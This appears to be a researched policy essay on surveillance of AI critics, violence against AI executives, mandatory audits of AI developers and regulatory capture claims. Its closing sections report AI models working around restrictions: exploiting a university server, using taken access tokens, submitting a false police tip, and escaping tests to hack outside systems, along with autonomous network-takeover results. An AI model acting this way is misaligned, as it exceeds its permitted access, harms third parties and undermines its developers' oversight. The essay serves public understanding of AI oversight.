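The analysts admitted to "a lack of specific information on plans" to attack data centres around Philadelphia. They still listed signs of a growing threat, which included small acts of vandalism but also calls for boycotts, "more disruptive First Amendment activity" and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills". The First Amendment protects free speech and peaceful protest, so the analysts were treating lawful political activity as a warning of violence.

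A police spokesman, Sergeant Eric Gripp, replied that such assessments provide "situational awareness" and don't characterise lawful activity as criminal. That fairly describes their formal status, but an officer who has read that complaints about electricity bills are a sign of danger may well be more suspicious of the people who make them.

The Intercept and Gizmodo describe officials reading posts and noting public meetings, but report no case in which police arrested or questioned someone merely for criticising AI. Neither offers evidence that AI companies asked for the monitoring. Fusion centres had earlier issued warnings about Black Lives Matter and opponents of oil pipelines, and 404 Media has obtained police briefings about campaigners against licence-plate cameras. The centres would probably have taken an interest in data-centre protests even if nobody had forecast unrest caused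 by AI.

Federal policy makes this monitoring more worrying. In National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, President Trump directed federal agencies to investigate political violence, with a focus on groups whose views he described as "anti-Americanism" and "anti-capitalism". Patel (2026) argues in *Co-opting Local Police to Suppress Dissent* that a presidential order has turned cooperation between federal and local police against the administration's opponents. A note about who spoke at a town hall is fairly harmless unless someone acts on it, which is more likely if federal agents are looking for people to investigate.

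### Attacks and threats

The police have real violence to worry about. On 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Four days later a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, setting a gate on fire, and then made threats at OpenAI's headquarters (AP, 2026).

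Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. According to *Beyond Misuse*, an article in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel, he was reportedly carrying kerosene and a list of AI executives, board members and investors with their home addresses. Fortune (2026) quotes the criminal complaint, which describes a document on "our impending extinction". Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty.

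Police in San Francisco have responded to several other threats against staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*. Five days after the attack on Altman's house, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed". The man said he needed to warn someone, and police did not arrest him. Some people who made threats had no evident objection to AI. In June an Oklahoma man threatened to come to Anthropic's office with a pistol because he couldn't get a refund.

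In Europe, saboteurs have mostly attacked infrastructure. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes an arson attack on the building site of an AI data centre near Paris in November 2025. The following January, an anarchist network that objected to AI's energy use cut power cables in Berlin, leaving 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses without electricity. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks that lone attackers and small cells are converging on similar targets with little coordination. He adds that nobody has compiled a comprehensive database of such attacks, which makes it hard to tell how fast the problem is growing.

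Liferaft, a vendor that scans social media and the dark web on behalf of large companies, told The Wall Street Journal that online threats against AI chiefs and data centres grew sevenfold between late February and May 2026, then fell somewhat in June. The shootings and firebombs make some increase believable, but Liferaft benefits commercially from alarm and decides what counts as a threat.

### Anthropic's "person-of-interest process"

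In September 2026 Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect, a progressive magazine, that Anthropic was building "an extensive monitoring system to keep tabs on activists" who oppose the rapid development of AI. He also accused the company of a "pre-crime" approach, in which it tries to predict incidents and sometimes reports people to the police before they have committed a crime.

His evidence came from a job advertisement, a podcast and earlier press reports. Anthropic had advertised for an intelligence specialist, at $180,000 to $230,000 a year, to track and investigate global threats. The advertisement listed "activism" among these, along with terrorism and crime. In the 2025 podcast, two of Anthropic's security managers spoke to the head of Samdesk, which sells them risk alerts. One manager recalled that Samdesk had given them an hour's warning that protesters had moved a demonstration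 earlier. Anthropic's team then found an executive another route and a service entrance to a hotel. The company's security programme manager said the goal was "proactive and predictive and preventative" work on threats.

Anthropic did not respond to the Prospect's request for comment. In July it had told The Wall Street Journal, "We track concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process". It said this helped it notice early when someone's behaviour was escalating, and that its security team was already tracking several of the people it had reported to the police.

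The hotel story is weak evidence of spying on activists. Bodyguards need to know where a crowd will be, and they can learn that without identifying any protesters. The talk of prediction came in a conversation with a supplier, where both sides had reason to make the work sound sophisticated. The person-of-interest process is more serious because it tracks individuals. Anthropic says it tracks "concerning behavior", which might mean only threats, but the word "activism" in the advertisement suggests a wider interest. The company hasn't explained what makes someone a person of interest or how long they remain one. The evidence shows that Anthropic monitors protests and tracks some individuals, but not that it keeps files on peaceful activists.

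Anthropic also finds threats by scanning its customers' conversations. In August 2026 it reported a user to San Francisco police for writing that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights". The man later said he was joking. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* notes that police neither arrested nor charged him. Anthropic said it had banned the account "consistent with our standard practice" and referred the case to the police, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc’d To The FBI After A Korean User Threatened To Bomb* (2026). Boguslaw adds that the company refused to show officers the messages, citing internal policy. This protected the user's privacy but made it harder for the police to judge whether he was dangerous.

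On 2 December, South Korean police searched the home of a man who had told Claude he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. They had a tactical unit on standby and found no explosives, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'*. The man said the chatbot's answers had annoyed him. Neither he nor the man in San Francisco appears to have been a campaigner, so these cases are better evidence of false alarms than of efforts to target dissenters. If Anthropic had ignored either message and an attack had followed, it would also have faced severe criticism, as OpenAI did after Tumbler Ridge.

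Boguslaw (2026) reports in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that AI industry groups want the government to classify AI as critical infrastructure, as it does dams and hospitals. The classification would let AI companies and federal law enforcement share more information about American citizens. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued publicly for it in August on the grounds that almost every other critical sector now relies on AI.

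Boguslaw's unnamed sources predict that the main effect would be more surveillance of critics, but readers can't check these sources' knowledge or motives. A hospital that depends on AI needs it to keep working, but protecting a data centre doesn't require a company to pass on the names of people who protest outside it, and the rules could forbid that.

### Suspicion as evidence

Police suspicious activity reports record behaviour that somebody thinks might precede a crime. Spencer Reynolds, senior counsel at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, thinks these reports are often very unreliable because they rely on vague or innocent behaviour and leave room for an officer's biases, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *US law enforcement has one domestic target in sight*. The Northern Virginia Regional Intelligence Center, for example, has listed photography and observation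 as suspicious. A person photographing a data centre could be planning to attack it, but is much more likely to be a journalist or a neighbour preparing for a planning meeting.

Opposition to data centres is an even worse clue to who might attack one. A Gallup poll found that seven in ten Americans oppose having a data centre nearby, which is more than 180 million adults. If 1,000 of them intended to attack a data centre, that would be about one in every 180,000 opponents. Police who started with everyone who opposed data centres would face the same problem as the operators of Bostrom's panopticon, but with far less accurate information.

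Explicit threats are a better place to start, because following them up doesn't require monitoring a budget meeting. In a podcast interview months before the attack on Altman's house, Moreno-Gama reportedly suggested "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of a health insurance company.

Reynolds's distrust also has a historical basis. *A New Vision for Domestic Intelligence* (Reynolds and Patel, 2023) cites findings, including some by Congress and by DHS's own lawyers and inspector general, that the department's intelligence officers abused counterterrorism powers to suppress racial justice protests after the murder of George Floyd. Private firms have also monitored activists. In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor apologised because the state's homeland security office had hired a firm that reported on anti-fracking activists and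 others.

Lubrano wants companies to assess threats and protect their staff, and in *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) he calls for businesses, universities and government agencies to share intelligence. But he opposes treating critics of AI as a security threat. He argues that people whom technology harms deserve a say in how it develops. He also thinks repression would help extremists recruit by supporting their claim that technology exists to control people.

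*Beyond Misuse* reaches the same conclusion about repression, but it is a theoretical article that doesn't test its hypotheses, and Lubrano doesn't measure the effect either. The prediction is plausible, but Lubrano's argument that critics deserve a hearing doesn't depend on it. Officials can follow his advice by protecting the people and places that attackers target. Anthropic's detour to the service entrance did this, whereas Philadelphia's list of warning signs directed attention to the critics.

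### When people who warn of catastrophe become suspects

Most arguments for monitoring AI start from what the technology or its users might do. The New York bureau's forecast instead concerns how the public might react to AI. Like an AI risk narrative, it is a prediction of harm used to justify vigilance, but the bureau wrote it for other officials, not the public. The official reasoning is about riots and sabotage, with almost nothing about extinction or loss of control.

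People who fear extinction appear in this case mainly as possible suspects. Members of groups such as Pause AI and Stop AI demonstrate outside AI companies because they think unrestrained development could harm humanity. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes such groups as an expression of genuine public concern, not extremism. But the police have some reason to be interested in their beliefs. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reports that the lockdown followed an alleged threat by someone who had featured in a Stop AI press release. Someone certain that everyone is about to die may also find it easier to justify killing an executive.

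After the attack on Altman's house, San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, criticised the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Police who treated such rhetoric as a warning sign would have to flag the heads of three leading AI companies, who have also warned of catastrophe. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

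Monitoring could also weaken efforts to control those companies. Many protesters want governments to regulate AI developers more strictly. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told The Intercept he hoped police scrutiny would not discourage public debate about data centres, but nobody has measured whether it does. If people stay away from meetings because the police may be taking notes, politicians will hear less from the public and relatively more from the industry's lobbyists.

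## Mandatory outside audits of AI developers

In the summer of 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of the companies that build the most powerful AI models, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law is openly concerned with catastrophe, whereas most of the monitoring that governments and companies have adopted so far was motivated more by trade rivalry, child safety or ordinary crime.

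The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by giving expert help with a weapon such as a pathogen, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. These are the dangers that AI risk narratives describe, though the casualty threshold is far below extinction. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

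### How an audit works

An outside audit is an examination of an AI developer by a body it does not own, against a stated standard. In Illinois it will work like this:

1. The developer writes and publishes a "frontier AI framework". This explains how it identifies dangerous abilities, reduces the risks, protects its models from theft and decides whether to release them.
2. From 2028, the developer hires an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
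3. The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking.
4. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls.
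5. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.
6. If the developer has broken the rules, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

This kind of audit checks compliance, which is different from testing what a model can do. Suppose a company promises to test each new model for its ability to help someone make a pathogen, and to withhold any model that scores above a certain level. A compliance auditor checks the records to see whether staff ran the test and acted on the result. Someone testing the model's abilities gets access to the model and tries to extract the dangerous help. A company could therefore pass the compliance audit with a dangerous model if its own test was too easy, or fail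 with a harmless model because nobody ran the test.

Illinois requires only the compliance audit, and the developer writes much of the standard for it. The Act lists the subjects that a framework must cover but lets the developer set the level at which an ability counts as dangerous. Vague frameworks will therefore be easier to comply with than precise ones. The draft Great American AI Act, a federal proposal, would also require auditors to judge whether the frameworks themselves are adequate. Licensed auditors would examine large developers twice a year, according to *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a state bill.

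The Illinois auditor will also see more than the officials who enforce the law. A developer may redact whatever it thinks necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and the Act entitles the attorney general only to the redacted report, on request. The developer must explain each redaction as far as secrecy allows and keep the full report for five years after it withdraws the model. The attorney general could therefore presumably seek the full report in a lawsuit, but would find it hard to know when to sue without having read the redacted passages.

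The fines are small for the companies they apply to. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million need an audit, so the maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. If the audit cost more than $1 million, a company that didn't mind the bad publicity could save money by skipping it once.

### Five sets of rules compared

The table compares Illinois's law with two other state laws, a bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress, and the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

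| Rules | Is an outside audit required? | Who may audit | Who pays | Could auditors reach users' data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not through an audit |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | No | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not through an audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | The developer | Possibly, if they need it to check compliance |
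| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Yes, periodically | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The developer may pay | Unclear, though the proposals behind the bill focus on models and company reports |
| White House Accord | No, but six companies have promised one | An "independent external auditor" | Each company hires its own | Unclear, though the promises concern models |

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek penalties (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). An earlier version would have required a yearly audit, with the results going to the attorney general, but legislators dropped that requirement. New York's law is similar to California's. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that compared both laws with Illinois's, treats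 the audit requirement as Illinois's main innovation.

Without an auditor, California and New York have to rely on incident reports, employees who speak up and what developers publish. These sources can reveal a good deal, but employees take a personal risk when they report their employer, and incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong.

Anthropic's draft bill would have registered evaluators periodically examine an AI company and its models. Politico obtained the draft in October 2026, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises Politico's report. If the evaluators found an "imminent" risk of the kinds the bill covers, they would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its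 developer's controls, and involve more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage, the same threshold as in Illinois.

In Illinois, a bad report can lead to a fine, but the model stays on sale. Under Anthropic's bill, a bad report could lead a court to withdraw the model, but only if the danger were extreme and immediate. A company that ignored its own safety rules without creating such a danger would not risk suspension.

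President Trump signed the White House Accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to run those controls, an outside auditor to check them, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. Trump called the promises "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Under the Accord, the promises could become law only "over time".

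CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, deadlines the White House announced on 3 December. The companies could therefore hire auditors a month before settling what the auditors are supposed to check. The board committees also aim to hold their first reviews by the end of January, which leaves very little time to complete a useful audit beforehand.

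### Whether auditors would read users' conversations

The people named in the Illinois system are mostly insiders. Each audit report must list the staff who worked on it and any conflicts of interest. A privately held developer must also tell the state who owns 5% or more of it. The Act doesn't create a register of people who use AI.

Users' data could still come into an audit. If a developer claims in its framework to detect and block people trying to make weapons, an auditor might want to read real conversations to check whether the detection works. The audit clause doesn't mention users' conversations, and its only test is whether the auditor reasonably needs the material. The permitted restrictions on copying and removing documents are meant to protect companies and public safety, but they would also make it harder for an auditor to take someone's private messages. If an auditor's working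 papers end up with the state, they are exempt from public records requests.

An auditor could avoid most of this intrusion by sending the system invented requests, or by reading a sample from which the company had removed names. The Act could require auditors to try those methods first with little added burden. Even without that requirement, an audit would intrude much less than the monitoring AI companies already do, since the auditor would check a sample once a year for failures by the company.

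Audits for other purposes could be more intrusive. In July 2026, California's legislature was considering two bills that would require yearly audits of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. An auditor checking how such a chatbot responds to a distressed teenager has a stronger reason to read intimate conversations than one checking whether a laboratory followed its rules on pathogens.

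### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A yearly audit covers what a developer has already done. Two companies have also let outsiders work alongside their staff, which could reveal problems sooner.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

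OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an organisation to delay its report.

A delay could matter more than a redaction, because readers can usually see that a company has blacked out a sentence and may ask why, but they won't know about a report that hasn't appeared. If the report warns about a model that the company is about to release, a few weeks' delay could make the warning useless. OpenAI can only request a delay, so the effect depends largely on how often the evaluators agree.

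The comparison with bank examiners also overstates METR's independence. A bank examiner works for the government and can enter without the bank's approval, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic at the company's invitation. Unless the contract prevents it, Anthropic could later reduce their access. Someone with an employee's access may also come across staff messages or customers' data, so the privacy terms deserve as much attention as the publishing terms.

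An earlier METR review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covered the danger of AI speeding up AI research. The reviewers read a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. They found that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests and monitoring for signs that research was accelerating, and they tried to mark each conclusion that depended on such evidence. Readers still have to trust METR about what it saw, but that is better than having to trust Anthropic alone.

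### Who would get the work

Very few organisations can do these audits. Business groups opposing an audit bill in California described the market as "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked agreed procedures or rules of professional conduct. They had a reason to exaggerate, but Anthropic (2026), which wants compulsory evaluation, also wrote in its *Advanced AI Framework* that a mature group of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist.

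The kind of audit a law requires will affect who gets the work. Specialists such as METR and Apollo Research have an advantage in testing models. Accounting and consulting firms have long experience of checking whether companies follow their own procedures, which is most of what the Illinois Act requires. The Act requires "generally accepted auditing standards" and experience of employing or contracting AI safety experts, so a large accounting firm could win the contract and hire the experts it needs.

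The clearest evidence of lobbying by a would-be auditor comes from California, where a group called Fathom sponsored SB 813 in 2025. In its original form, the bill would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, its developer would have had a defence against being sued, except for intentional misconduct. *SB 813* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version, described Fathom as "an entity with hopes of becoming" a certifier. Fathom had estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were qualified.

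That bill closely matched the critics' account of vendors. Certifiers would have sold AI companies valuable protection from lawsuits, and Fathom would have had few competitors. The bill also left certifiers to audit their own independence from the industry.

Legislators removed nearly everything that would have made auditing AI developers an attractive business. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, became law in September 2026. California will designate qualified auditors, known as independent verification organisations, and set rules on their competence and conflicts of interest. They may charge market rates, but no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit, a completed audit will be relevant evidence but will not settle the case. The law gives Fathom, which was still the bill's sponsor in July, a way to gain official recognition.

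Accountants also nearly gained a formal role. The June 2026 version of the bill would have created a commission to write audit standards, with a seat for the president of the state board that regulates accountants. A July amendment gave the regulator's seat to a practising accountant with experience of "assurance services" for AI, whose profession hoped to sell the audits. The committee attributed this and other changes to feedback from stakeholders, but didn't say who had asked for this one. The final law has no commission.

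There is little evidence of lobbying by auditors outside California. In Illinois, the known pressure on the audit clause came from other groups, and the AI developers that will have to buy audits seem to have had more influence on the law than auditors did. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the emergency management agency and a group called Secure AI. The amendments clarified auditors' qualifications and the contents of an audit, and added protection for confidential information. Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly supported the bill.

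California's new law could still help create a larger market for audits. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive, and MLex (2026) expects the two laws to prepare the way for compulsory audits. Once a state has a list of approved auditors, legislators who want to require audits have one less objection to answer, and the auditors on the list will have good reason to support the requirement.

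Most of the auditors' future customers may be businesses whose audits have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Only a few companies are large enough to need an audit under the Illinois law. California's legislators have proposed audits of software that makes decisions about people's jobs or housing, medical AI that might be biased, and chatbots that children use. Those rules could apply to far more businesses. For now, an auditor that specialises in the largest AI developers would have so few possible clients that losing one could ruin it, which is a reason to worry about its independence.

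### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and now chair of the president's council of science advisers, is the best-known critic of the large developers' proposals. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that threatened start-ups, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), a sympathetic account on a partisan site. In August 2026 he said that a proposed federal regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that models would have to wait for approval and that China would win.

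The suspicion extends beyond Sacks's side of politics. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, published in the left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026) argued for regulation but against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies might simply want to block new competitors.

The size thresholds make it unlikely that the audit requirements are meant to burden start-ups. Illinois requires an audit only if a developer has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and, together with its affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. Anthropic's June framework has a lower computing threshold, 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but covers only companies with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research and development spending. The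 table applies both tests to some imaginary companies.

| Imaginary company | Largest training run | Audit in Illinois? | Evaluation under Anthropic's framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $20 million in revenue and a small research budget | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No | No |
| Laboratory with no revenue that spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | No | Yes |
| AI company with $600 million in revenue | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No | Yes |
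| AI company with $600 million in revenue | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes | Yes |
| Conglomerate with $50 billion in revenue, hardly any of it from AI, that spends $300 million a year on AI research | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes | No |

The start-up is exempt under both. In Illinois, a small developer that crossed the computing threshold would still have to publish basic information about its model and report serious incidents, usually within 72 hours, but these duties are much lighter than an audit.

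Sacks's argument is stronger for companies just above the revenue threshold. No Illinois audit has taken place yet, so any estimate of the cost is a guess. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but 0.01% of the revenue of one earning $50 billion. That probably wouldn't put the smaller company out of business, but it would help the market leaders slightly. The cost would rise if states adopted conflicting rules, as TechNet, a trade group that opposed SB 813, has warned.

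The exemption could also shrink. Anthropic wants a government agency to review at least once a year which developers the rules cover. It also suggests that a threshold based on a model's abilities may eventually make sense, because developers may need less computing power to build a dangerous model. Such a threshold is reasonable for safety, but if the agency also dropped the revenue and spending tests, small companies would lose their protection. In Illinois, the thresholds are part of the Act, so changing them would take a vote.

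Sacks's complaint about queues applies to some proposals more than others. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft and wanted regulators to block models that failed safety tests, which could well cause delays. Illinois's yearly audit, by contrast, doesn't delay releases, and according to press reports, Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to go to court to stop a model.

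In a September post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks also accused Anthropic and OpenAI of seeking an approval process that would replace product liability (companies' legal responsibility for harm their products cause). This fairly described the original SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, but it is wrong about Anthropic's framework, which says that following federal rules should not protect a company from being sued under state law.

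He also claimed that METR was not independent because it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Townhall offers no evidence for this, but it is reasonable to ask whether an organisation that now works inside both leading companies is independent. Anthropic's framework says evaluators should disclose their funding, shareholdings and past employment. It warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies choose the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that officials could assign evaluators at random, and raises the possibility of paying them from a common industry fund. The draft bill, as reported, lets companies pay their evaluators directly.

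The bill's limits on government are stronger evidence of self-interest. The bill would override state rules on outside audits, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, so it could displace the Illinois law that Anthropic supported. In June, Anthropic said federal law should override state law only if it was at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. The draft seems to fall short of that standard. The framework covers the danger of AI systems speeding up research into more dangerous AI, but the reported grounds for suspending a model do not. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House.

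The draft would also make the Commerce Department the only federal body that could seek a model's suspension, and it would need a judge's order. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that rule, because the government made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. The company had also fallen out with the Pentagon earlier that year. Requiring a judge's approval is a sensible protection against officials who want to punish a company for its politics, but it would also make it harder for the government to act quickly against Anthropic when the danger was real. This part of the bill would mainly protect the largest developers from the government, whereas Sacks worries that they will use regulation against their competitors.

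## Whether oversight is worth having whoever supplies it

Most suspicion about AI audits concerns who designs, sells or pays for them. Someone who defends oversight can accept all of it. Anthropic may want rules that suit Anthropic, and auditors may want clients, but those motives don't reduce the harm a model could do. On this view, whether a developer needs an outside check depends on how much harm its systems could do and whether others can rely on it to find and report its own failures.

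This defence is stronger than the comparison with smoke alarms suggests. A homeowner who skips the alarm mostly endangers their own household. When an AI agent breaks into another company's network, the victim never agreed to the risk, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Lawsuits and bad publicity can punish the developer, but only if somebody finds out. The defence also applies to ordinary accidents, so people who think extinction is far-fetched can still accept it.

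A rough formula separates the parts of the argument:

value of a check = chance of a serious failure × chance that the developer misses or hides it × chance that an outsider catches it in time × harm

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $1 billion of damage, that it would miss or hide 30% of such dangers, and that an outsider would catch half of those. With these invented numbers, the outside check is worth 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.5 × $1 billion = $1.5 million a year. An audit that cost $5 million a year would cost more than it saved. If the accident could do $100 billion of damage, the same audit would be worth $150 million a year.

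The auditor's motives affect only the auditor's chance of catching the problem, and perhaps the price. The other terms in the formula depend on the technology and the developer, and events in 2026 provided some evidence about both.

### Anthropic's late discoveries

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which its models did things on real websites that they should not have done. Federal, state and local agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

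Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several cases. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands and finish its calculations. Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a local government's property map and used them to reach data that normally costs money. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after losing the practice copy. Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Many of the tasks were unclear or impossible from the start.

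In the strangest case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a police tip form about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about the murder. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text and wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

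Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to report it. The police had marked it as spam and knew nothing about its origin until Anthropic contacted them, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

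The tip did almost no harm, and a company might reasonably look harder for serious failures. But Anthropic was also slow to find a more serious one. In July 2026 it searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did, and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The search missed a batch of transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff noticed the batch in August, while collecting material to share with METR, the outside evaluator. It contained a fourth incident, from January.

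This is the best evidence from 2026 that developers need outside checks. Preparing for METR's review exposed a failure that Anthropic's own search had missed, before METR had read the file. The timing of that search also suggests that Anthropic needed prompting. Anthropic says it began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked other companies. Anthropic may have had other reasons to start then, but some of the incidents were already three months old.

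Some of the same history favours Anthropic. Its own staff found all these cases, and the company published them. After the fourth incident, it scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes software the company has built that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. When Anthropic tried its new safeguards on the October cases, they stopped every one, according to Search Engine Journal. This is only partly reassuring, because failures that engineers have already studied are much easier to block than ones they haven't seen.

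An annual audit of paperwork would probably have missed the false tip too. The evidence better supports giving outsiders access to a company's records and requiring companies to report incidents quickly. A spokesman for the US Federal Trade Commission said in October that immediate disclosure was "not optional", according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). OpenAI needed the reminder as well, since it had apologised in September after one of its agents hacked an Australian health data portal.

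These failures happened during the companies' own tests and internal work, so an outsider could look for similar ones without reading customers' conversations. The case for oversight is therefore strongest where oversight involves the least surveillance of the public, and it is much weaker as a reason to check the identity of everyone who uses a chatbot.

### What the newest models can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published new evidence about the danger on 1 December 2026. Its paper *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reports how OpenAI's models performed against a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to take control of the network's research systems without login details or human help.

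GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network, AISI had switched off some of its Windows protections, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services directly. The deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

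AISI also disabled the safeguards that limit what the models will do for the public, so the result is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could achieve with them. This matters less for accidents inside AI companies, because developers switch off the same kind of safeguards for their own cybersecurity tests, and Claude was running without them when it reached real systems. A model that tends to work around restrictions is much more worrying if it can also break into a well-defended network. However, the evidence for the tendency comes mostly from Anthropic's models, and the evidence for the ability comes mostly from OpenAI's.

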